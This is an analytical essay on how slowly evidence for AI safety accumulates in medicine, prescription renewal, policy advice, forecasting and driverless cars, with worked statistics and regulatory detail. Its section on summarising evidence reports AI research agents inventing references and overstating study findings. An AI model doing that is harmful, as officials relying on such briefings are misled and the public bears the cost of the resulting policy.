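To show that an AI system makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 consultations, a health service would need about 30,000 consultations without a serious error, by the rule of three. Penda's trial enrolled about 400 patients a week in the AI group, and at that pace the test would take almost a year and a half. If an expert needed ten minutes to check each consultation, the checking would take 5,000 hours.

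This calculation assumes that the expert can recognise an error from the record. Often the only sign is that a patient gets worse, which also happens under good care, so researchers need a comparison group. Suppose that 0.4% of patients normally go to hospital or die, and AI reduces this to 0.3%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.003 × 0.997) / 0.001² ≈ 55,000 patients.

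That is about 110,000 patients in total, before adjusting for similarities among patients of the same clinician. These rates are close to those in Penda's trial, where 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went to hospital. Agweyu and colleagues likewise cite a need for more than 100,000 patients. They found no sign that the tool had caused serious harm, but they warn against treating that as proof of equal safety.

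### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. AI products usually go through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. IDx-DR had no equivalent on the market, so it went through De Novo review, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval. A 510(k) clearance seldom requires a randomised trial, so a company may have shown only that its cleared system is accurate on stored cases.

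Companies used to need a new submission for any significant change to a cleared device. Since December 2022, US law has let them submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain its eye-screening model for a new camera and set the accuracy it must reach. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. How much protection a plan provides depends on its tests. If a plan for a mammography system had tested only cancers already found at screening, Transpara's new version would have appeared to be a clear improvement.

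The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions from FDA review if it advises health professionals rather than patients, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. A tool like AI Consult, which comments on typed notes, might qualify for the exemption in the US. The exemption relies on clinicians to check the advice, but automation bias makes them less likely to do so.

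The European Union's Medical Device Regulation is stricter about such software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, and an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess it. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. The EU's AI Act also treats AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk, which adds requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

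The United Kingdom's rules derive from older EU directives and put some software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has said it intends to move much of this software to a higher class. Since 2024 it has run the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test how to gather evidence for AI devices. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

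### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

IDx-DR makes a diagnosis on its own, but a doctor still decides on the treatment. Utah went further in January 2026, when it began letting residents renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through Doctronic, an AI service, for $4 each. The state runs a "regulatory sandbox", under which officials can waive laws for companies with promising technology (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

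The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, asks about the patient's medical history and passes doubtful cases to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine or change a treatment. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds that the list excludes pain medicines, attention-deficit medicines and injections, and that the company has malpractice insurance for the AI.

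According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 renewal requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone unless its own rules call for a clinician. Even if all 1,250 renewals in a group were free of serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1 in 417. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, but it is high for a heart medicine that thousands of people take.

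The company's evidence before the launch also came from a different task. It reported that the AI's treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but none of these cases tested whether a long-term prescription was still appropriate. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months of the pilot, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget reports that physicians considered 69% of the AI's referrals to a human appropriate. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the AI was not necessarily wrong when they disagreed with it. An early update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the disagreements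 involved at most "minor-to-moderate risk".

Later figures are less reassuring. Of 2,317 requests from January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600. Volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state, and in 13 of the renewals they examined, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. That is a little over 2% if they examined all of the nearly 600 renewals, and more if they examined only some. The company says its AI agreed with doctors 97% of the time and caused no adverse events. If none of 600 renewals caused serious harm, that would support a claim that fewer than 1 in 200 do. It would be weaker evidence about the AI acting alone, because physicians were still reviewing every order in July.

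Critics object most to the AI's limited access to patient records. Nonalgorithmic quotes an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions, who note that no public document shows the system can read laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some medicines on the list need regular blood tests. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," the researchers write. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state office weighs the value of these records against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. This is the right comparison, since a busy doctor may also approve a renewal without opening the file. But doctors who do open it can notice problems the rules don't cover.

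Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news and asked the state to suspend it in April. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision. That reason holds only for the first phase. The state has since removed two drugs from the pilot's list. The FDA has not intervened. It told Politico that the matter was outside its remit, although the exemption for decision-support software covers only tools that advise professionals.

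In October, Utah approved three more pilots and announced a network of outside evaluators. In one, August AI will also renew prescriptions. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that this pilot includes better links to health records and an independent evaluation, which addresses two of the main complaints about Doctronic. Another company, Nolla Health, already lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician checks prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then checks at least 10% each month. The pilot covers only eight creams and gels, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, so a few hundred cases are much better evidence here than they would be for heart medicines.

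### Delay and hidden harm

Waiting for evidence also harms patients. In MS NOW's *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem*, an emergency physician describes a woman who ran out of blood pressure medicine, couldn't see her doctor for weeks and waited four hours in an emergency room for a renewal. The physician still opposes Utah's pilot because it removes the doctor from the decision. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) presents the doctors' objections as an obstacle to affordable care. For screening, the effect of delay can be estimated. If MASAI's results hold elsewhere, a programme that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 more cancers each year with AI. Early diagnosis would extend the lives of some, but not all, of those women.

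The argument for caution is that software repeats a mistake much faster than a doctor does. Suppose a doctor has a habit that seriously harms 1 in 2,000 patients. At 4,000 consultations a year, the doctor would harm two people a year. An AI service with the same fault and 100,000 consultations a day would harm 50 people a day, or 1,500 if the fault went unnoticed for a month. Noticing it could take much longer, because a patient who gets worse after a bad prescription renewal looks like any other patient whose illness has progressed. Alan Smith, who chairs the Utah board, told its March meeting he was afraid "that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths".

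Which argument is stronger depends on what care patients would get otherwise and how soon an error would show. The case for moving quickly is good for AI-assisted mammography, where a radiologist still reads every image and a large trial has found no increase in missed cancers. It is weaker for unsupervised renewals of medicines that need blood tests, because the harm is slow to appear and nobody checks the results. A doctor or pharmacist could instead extend a prescription for a few days while someone checks the record, which would have spared the woman in the emergency room her wait.

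Trials can also be faster than the developers' complaints suggest. Penda enrolled all its trial patients in 12 weeks because the tool and the data collection were built into the clinics' ordinary record system, although another 11 months passed before a journal accepted the paper. Utah could use the same approach by offering AI renewal to a random half of the people who request it and ordinary renewal to the rest, then comparing missed doses, hospital visits and overdue blood tests. Half the patients would get the faster service immediately, and the state would learn whether it helped them.

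## Evidence for use in policy design

Utah could compare AI prescription renewals with ordinary ones because it can treat two groups of patients differently at the same time. A government can rarely do that with a tax or a planning law, which applies to everyone at once and leaves no untreated group for comparison. The effects may take years to appear, and by then prices, technology and the government may have changed. People also adapt to a policy. If the state pays firms to hire workers under 25, some firms will turn away 26-year-olds, and others will claim the money for people they would have hired anyway. Even if everyone agreed on the effects, people would still disagree about whether the policy had succeeded, because they wanted different things from it.

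Nobody can therefore measure a single error rate for AI policy advice. It is more useful to split the work into tasks and ask what someone can check in each.

| Task | What someone can check | Time until the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising evidence | Whether each source exists and supports the claim | Minutes per claim |
| Analysing consultation responses | Whether people who read the same responses sort them the same way | Days |
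| Estimating costs and effects | Whether the estimate matches the accounts or a later trial | Months to years |
| Drafting rules | Whether the text is lawful and gives the intended result in test cases | Days to weeks |
| Forecasting | Whether the event happened | Weeks to years |
| Choosing between goals | Whether the advice describes the options correctly, but not whether the choice is right | Never, for the choice itself |

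### Summarising evidence

AI research agents search the web and write long reports with citations, much as a junior policy analyst does. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of the web addresses they cite are made up. The risk is higher for obscure topics, and policy questions are often obscure. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews a study in which GPT-4o, an older model, invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar disorders.

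A citation can link to a real source that does not support the claim. In one set of 100 research tasks, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with web search. At those rates, a briefing with 60 citations would contain about 13 unsupported claims if Deep Research wrote it and about four if Claude did. On another set, drawn from questions people had asked the search company Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a test of 14 models, found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but that factual accuracy was their weakest area and fell as the models searched more.

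Research agents also tend to drop a study's qualifications. Suppose a study finds that cash grants slightly raised school attendance among 200 families in one city. A summary that says "cash grants improve attendance" overstates the finding, even though the study it cites is real and relevant. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that, for most systems it tested, more than half the claims had faults of this kind that were serious enough to matter. For Gemini Deep Research, up to 35% of claims were severely affected. Officials are particularly vulnerable to this error because the qualifications often determine whether a result applies to their own country.

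Missing evidence is harder to notice than invented evidence. In *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026), GPT-5 found 91.8% of the relevant documents in a screening task, so it missed about one in twelve. The systems did worst at interpreting the evidence and combining different kinds of sources. Newer models may do better, but officials can measure omissions only by having someone search independently for the evidence on a sample of questions.

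### Invented references in official reports

In July 2025 the consulting company Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department (DEWR) on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. According to Paoli (2025), the report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. A journalist's enquiry released by DEWR shows that a welfare academic had noticed the errors. Deloitte had charged A$440,000 and agreed to a partial refund. It apologised in a letter dated 14 October (Deloitte (2025)). By then the department had published a corrected version, which it corrected again in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

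Similar cases followed. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* describes a 526-page Deloitte report on healthcare for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, and two reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes (5%) in one of the ENISA reports were incorrect. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 because at least six of its 67 references (9%) were invented. ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy* adds that the invented articles were attributed to real journals, whose editors confirmed that the articles did not exist, so readers could not have spotted the problem just by recognising the journals' names.

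These are the cases that made the news, so they don't show how common the problem is. An invented reference doesn't prove that a recommendation is wrong, but it does show that nobody opened the source, so probably nobody checked whether the real sources supported the text either. At five minutes each, one person could have looked up South Africa's 67 references in less than six hours.

iAfrica reports that Canada has since changed its contract terms to require suppliers to disclose any use of AI. Disclosure depends on suppliers being honest, as curl found with its bug reporters. A more useful condition would require suppliers to provide the supporting passage for each cited claim. Someone at the department could then check a random sample in an afternoon.

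Even genuine papers may cite works that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references, conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 such citations. An analyst who copies a reference from a real paper without opening the cited work can therefore repeat a false citation.

### Analysing consultation responses

Governments often invite comments before changing a rule, and officials sort the responses into themes. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the UK runs about 500 public consultations a year at an estimated cost of £20 million, or £40,000 each. The UK government's AI tool, Consult, proposes themes from the responses. Officials add, edit or remove themes, and Consult then assigns every response to one or more of them.

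The main measure of its accuracy is the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of the correct themes that the tool found. If P is precision and R is recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) compared the themes Consult assigned with those reviewers chose in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, which had about 2,000 responses. Consult's F1 score was 0.76, and its ranking of themes was almost the same as the reviewers'. For comparison, if Consult gave a response four themes and a reviewer removed one and added another, precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.75. In a later test on evidence about the water industry, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82, while human reviewers scored 0.74 against each other (UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*).

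The Scottish reviewers, however, started from Consult's sorting of the responses and left it unchanged for 60% of them. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports a median review time of 23 seconds per response. The savings come from this speed, which would let one person review 2,000 responses in about 13 hours. But automation bias may have made the reviewers agree with Consult more often, so a fairer test would have them sort a random sample before seeing the tool's version.

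A consultation should also bring rare but important objections to light, and a tool could miss these while still ranking the themes correctly. For example, it could miss five engineers among 2,000 respondents who point out that a rule would make a safety test impossible. Officials should therefore search separately for rare objections and plant a few to see whether the tool finds them. The scores also don't show whether the tool can recognise a campaign in which one person uses AI to send a thousand differently worded letters.

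### Estimating costs and effects

The cost of a policy depends partly on how many people use it. *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether Chinese workers in flexible jobs will join a pension scheme. The model did nearly as well as leading general models and also worked on a second survey. Its developers restrict it to estimates for whole groups. They leave systematic tests of changed policies to future work, so the model may be wrong about who would join under new rules even if it predicts who joins under today's.

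Some researchers predict the results of survey experiments by asking a language model to play the respondents. They describe a person of a given age, sex and political outlook, show the model one version of a message and record its answer. They repeat this for a representative sample, then do the same with another version, and the difference between the average answers is the predicted effect. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *AI Forecasting*, did this with GPT-4 for 70 American survey experiments. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved, and accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies.

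The predicted effects were nevertheless systematically too large, according to the version published in *Nature* in 2026. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. Predictions of 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 3, but a government that relied on them would expect twice the benefit it got. The predictions would still help it choose which of three leaflets to test. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated respondents unreliable as substitutes for people and proposes combining model predictions with human data.

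*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on real programmes. Vivalt gave models the plans economists had registered before their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. To keep the answers out of the training data, she used only papers that first appeared after each model's cutoff date. For 862 results from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is less than one point.

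Most programmes have small effects, though, so a forecaster who always predicted zero would often be close too. The mean squared error was 0.021 for Astra, 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Some of this error is chance variation in the trials, which no forecaster could predict. For the results where Vivalt could remove that variation, the figures were 0.0145 for Astra and 0.0383 for the zero forecast. Their square roots are 0.12 and 0.20. Since the zero forecast's error is the effect itself, Astra's typical error was still about 60% of the typical effect. Astra's forecasts are clearly better than none, but an official using them to judge whether a programme's benefits exceed its costs could easily get the wrong answer.

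The models estimated their uncertainty fairly well. They gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges did so 75–83% of the time. However, the sample favours well-described studies. Vivalt could match, standardise and keep only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions her procedure produced.

A correct forecast of a trial can also mislead about a national policy. In a French experiment that Bruno Crépon and colleagues published in 2013, young jobseekers who were offered help with their search found stable jobs more often than those who weren't, but partly at the expense of other jobseekers in the same towns. Using the difference between the two groups to predict the effect of a national policy would therefore greatly overestimate its benefit, even if a model had forecast that difference correctly.

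### Drafting rules

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Staff heard in a presentation that Gemini could do 80–90% of the writing, and the department's top lawyer said rules only needed to be good enough. The Washington Post had reported in July 2025 that the housing department used an AI tool to review more than 1,000 sections of its regulations for possible repeal. An employee said the tool sometimes misread the law. Neither report gives a measured error rate.

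Lawyers can check whether an agency has the power to make a rule, whether the rule's definitions agree with other laws and whether its cross-references are correct. Programmers can test the rule's content by turning it into code. Suppose a draft gives £1,000 to every household with an income of up to £20,000. Running thousands of imaginary households through the code would soon show that a household loses the whole £1,000 if its income rises £1 above the limit. The draft may match the minister's request exactly, so this is a failure of validation, and only the minister can decide whether the result is acceptable.

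US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider public comments, and courts can strike down a rule that lacks good reasons. Those checks depend on people having time to read the proposals. If AI lets an agency publish five times as many proposed rules, the same number of outside lawyers and campaigners will have a fifth as much time for each.

### Forecasting tournaments

AI systems improved very quickly at forecasting in 2026. The forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of AI bots with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions about events between January and May. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the bots scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the previous tournament, in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus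 Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these people worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and keep their forecasts updated. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is sound. Some AI systems may also owe their scores to betting prices they were shown. Dominus (2026) calculates that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, clearly beat the price they received. AI systems could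 not rely on such prices to forecast the effects of most new policies, because no betting market covers them.

Tournament questions also differ from policy questions. Officials want to know how adopting a policy would change what happens. Suppose a model gives a high chance that homelessness will rise if a city builds more shelters. The forecast may be right because cities build shelters when they expect homelessness to rise, even if shelters reduce it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested "if" questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results, which they can't do with a real country. Success in a game would still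 be only indirect evidence about real governments.

### A test with unpublished trials

A government could get much better evidence by asking an AI system to predict policy trials that researchers have finished but not yet published. The answers exist, so nobody has to wait years for them, but they can't be in the training data. The Social Science Prediction Platform already collects human predictions for such studies, on subjects from tax exemptions for food in Papua New Guinea to farming subsidies in India. The test would run as follows:

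1. Fix the model version, the questions and the pass mark in advance.
2. Give the system and a panel of experts the same trial plans, and lock away both sets of forecasts.
3. Score them when the results appear, alongside simple baselines such as "no effect" and the average of earlier trials.
4. If the system passes, run it in shadow operation inside a department.

Vivalt's study comes close, but it doesn't score an expert panel on the same questions, and it uses results that were already public. An expert panel alone would be too weak a comparison. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found that people overestimate effects on average and that expertise in the field doesn't make them more accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) is even less favorable to experts, so the comparison also needs simple-model baselines.

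Suppose the task is to predict whether each of five job programmes raised employment by at least two percentage points. The Brier score is again the average squared error, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. In earlier trials, 40% of programmes succeeded, so the baseline prediction is 40% for every programme.

| Trial | Result | AI system | Expert panel | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80% | 70% | 40% |
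| B | No | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| C | No | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| D | Yes | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| E | No | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Brier score | | 0.092 | 0.166 | 0.240 |

The AI system's score is

(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.4²) / 5 = 0.092

With the lowest score, the system beats the panel and the baseline. But if it had given trial C a 95% chance of success, its score would have been 0.271, the worst of the three. Five trials are far too few. Suppose the system is really better than the panel by 0.05, and the difference in squared error varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.25. For an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, the test needs

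(2.8 × 0.25 / 0.05)² ≈ 200 trials.

Asking forty questions about each of five trials would not replace 200 separate trials, because a forecaster who misunderstands a programme will probably get most of its questions wrong. Vivalt found 36 usable papers in most of a year, so finding 200 would take about five years, and testing would have to start again for a new model with a later training cutoff. Detecting an advantage of 0.1 would take only about 50 trials. Governments could shorten the wait by requiring every trial they fund to collect forecasts before the results come out.

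In shadow operation, officials would make decisions as usual while the system recorded its own dated advice, without anyone acting on it. After a year, officials could compare its forecasts of take-up, spending and delays with their own. Running the system this way would also expose failures that tidy trial plans don't, such as missing data or a vague request from a minister. But officials would see results only for policies the government adopted, so they wouldn't learn whether a policy that the system recommended and ministers rejected would have worked. Shadow operation also wouldn't show how lobbyists would behave once they knew that a model was reading their submissions.

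### Choosing between goals

Suppose one tax plan would raise average income by £300 a year but cost the poorest tenth of households £100 each, while another would give every household £100. Even if a system predicted all of this perfectly, which plan is better would still depend on how much the losses of the poorest count against the gains of everyone else.

Such choices can be built into a technical setting. Vivalt compares ranking interventions by their expected effect with ranking them by an optimistic estimate that has a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded. Depending on the model, switching between the two changes 21–40% of the interventions in the top tenth. Both rankings use the same forecasts but give different weight to a small chance of a large effect. A minister may not know that a programmer has already chosen that weight.

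In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that voters choose a measure of national welfare and betting markets pick the policies expected to raise it. AI forecasters could replace the markets. But people rarely agree on such a measure in advance, and they often discover what they care about while arguing over a particular road or school.

Those who want AI advice used sooner compare it with what governments do now. Vivalt points out that officials often have no trial to go by, so a forecast only has to be better than their own guess. Dan Schwarz, whose company FutureSearch sells AI forecasts, expects that by 2030 today's way of making decisions will look like "complete Stone Age thinking" (Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*). He has a financial interest in saying so, but the comparison with current practice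 is fair, and bad policies harm people while governments wait to approve better advice.

The objection from legitimacy would apply even if the advice were excellent. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), worries that people will lose the ability to understand and take part in public decisions that algorithms shape. On this view, someone who answers a consultation is owed a hearing as well as a correct record of the themes in their answer, and an official who spends 23 seconds on the answer may not be giving them that hearing.

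The objection is weak against a tool that checks footnotes or finds a cliff in a benefit rule, because officials can see the fault themselves and remain responsible for the decision. It is much stronger when a minister adopts a recommendation that nobody in the department can explain, because voters can't find out the reasoning they would need to argue against, even though they can remove the minister.

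## How long trust takes to build, and how it is extended or withdrawn

A department that has run an AI adviser in shadow operation for a year still has to decide what to let it do next, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Suppose that a benefits office wants an AI system to decide claims for housing support. It needs 3,000 checked decisions, and its officials can check 50 a day, which takes 60 days. Some wrong refusals come to light only when people appeal, so the office waits another 90 days. A review board then takes 60 days to decide:

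60 + 90 + 60 = 210 days

If the developer releases a new model every six months, the model the office approves will already be out of date. Doubling the number of checkers would save 30 days. AI could help with the checking and the paperwork, but it can't make people appeal sooner.

Rules and liability add to the wait. If the law has to change first, approval can take years, as it did for ACAS Xa. Insurers base their premiums on past claims, and a new system has none. A developer that would have to pay for every accident may hold back a system that would do more good than harm.

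### Computer-assisted proofs

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. They had reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check. Many mathematicians distrusted a proof that nobody could read in full. The part written by hand was also hard to check, and readers found errors in it that Appel and Haken had to repair. Four other mathematicians gave up on verifying the original and published a simpler proof in 1997, which still needed a computer. In 2005, 29 years after the announcement, Georges Gonthier completed a version that the proof assistant Rocq checked in full.

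It took 16 years to verify Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. Hales announced the proof in 1998, and a panel of 12 referees worked on it for years before reporting that they were 99% certain of it but couldn't check all the computer calculations. Hales then began a formal proof, which he thought might take 20 years. He and his collaborators finished it in 2014.

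Both theorems were true, and most of the delay came from the work of checking them. AI has since eliminated much of that work. OpenAI formalised its Navier–Stokes result in 17 hours, but Hansen's team then spent two weeks reading before discovering that the formal proof differs from the paper.

### Twin-engine flights over oceans

From 1953, US regulators generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport, because piston engines often failed. Jet engines proved far more reliable, but the limit stayed. In 1985 the FAA began to allow 120 minutes, enough for most routes across the North Atlantic, and in 1988 it allowed 180. Each extension depended on how often the airliner's type of engine shut down in flight. The maximum rate was about one shutdown in 20,000 engine hours for 120 minutes and one in 50,000 for 180.

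These rates are high enough to measure. By the rule of three, 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown support a claim of one in 50,000, and 25 twin-engine aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate that many in a year. The disaster that regulators feared, the loss of both engines, is far too rare to count, so they estimated it from single shutdowns. On a seven-hour flight, the chance that one engine stops and the other then fails within three hours is roughly

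14/50,000 × 3/50,000 ≈ 1 in 60 million.

That calculation assumes that failures are independent. In 1983 mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. All three lost their oil, and the crew barely got the aircraft back to Miami. The rules for long twin-engine flights therefore limit when the same mechanic may do the same job on both engines.

Regulators took 32 years to first extend the limit on how far twin-engine airliners could fly from an airport, and three more to extend it again. In 1995 they approved the Boeing 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport before it had carried any paying passengers, based on tests that simulated airline service. By then, they had learnt which evidence predicted safety. An AI system needs a similar warning sign that occurs often enough to be counted and is closely connected to the harm people fear, such as errors that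 reviewers correct before anyone acts on them.

### Driverless cars

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse, it must drive

ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

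without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, for an 80% chance of success. Injuries are so much more common that 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could establish the safety of its cars by test-driving alone before it released them.

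Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 without waiting for that evidence. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo, about 100 million of them in the previous six months. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of the miles needed still stands, but driving them would take fewer years because Waymo now has about 4,000 cars, rather than the 100 in their estimate.

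Waymo's total mileage still doesn't show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock's figure assumes no deaths, but in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Waymo itself considers its mileage too low to compare deaths. If its cars cut the death rate by 80%, the company would have an 87% chance of showing that their rate is below the human one after about 580 million miles. At 200 million miles a year, it would reach that distance around the start of 2028.

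There is already plenty of evidence on injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed comparisons that Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published in 2024 and 2025. The later one covers 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund, reports its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

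| Comparison with human drivers | Driverless miles | Injury crashes or claims | Broader measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer | 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% fewer | 88% fewer property-damage claims |
| IIHS | 50 million | 81% fewer | 68% fewer crashes that people would report to police |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer | 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened |

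The IIHS result matters most because Waymo's employees did not produce it, though it relies on the company's mileage and crash reports. The full study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*) had not passed peer review as of July. The researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes met that standard. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few miles, it was 4% higher.

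Waymo's own figures look best in San Francisco, where they show 90% fewer injury crashes than the human rate it uses for comparison. Its cars have similar injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on how well that human rate fits the streets Waymo drives on.

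Some critics say that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet of old ones mainly shows the value of automatic braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The insurance analysis largely answers this objection, because Waymo still had 86% fewer damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people in recent cars with modern driver aids.

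All this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the city streets they use. It doesn't cover snow, motorways or other companies, most of which publish little or nothing about their mileage. Two other companies lost their programmes after one crash each. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. California then suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company had misrepresented safety information.

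### How fast high-stakes use will spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI spreads slowly wherever safety is at stake. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, individual decisions to adopt those products, and diffusion, in which organisations and laws adapt. Better models speed up invention, but the later steps have their own limits on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take "decades, not months", in Prospect's summary, to transform most fields. They cite hospital systems that failed to predict sepsis and the many unusual situations that delayed self-driving cars.

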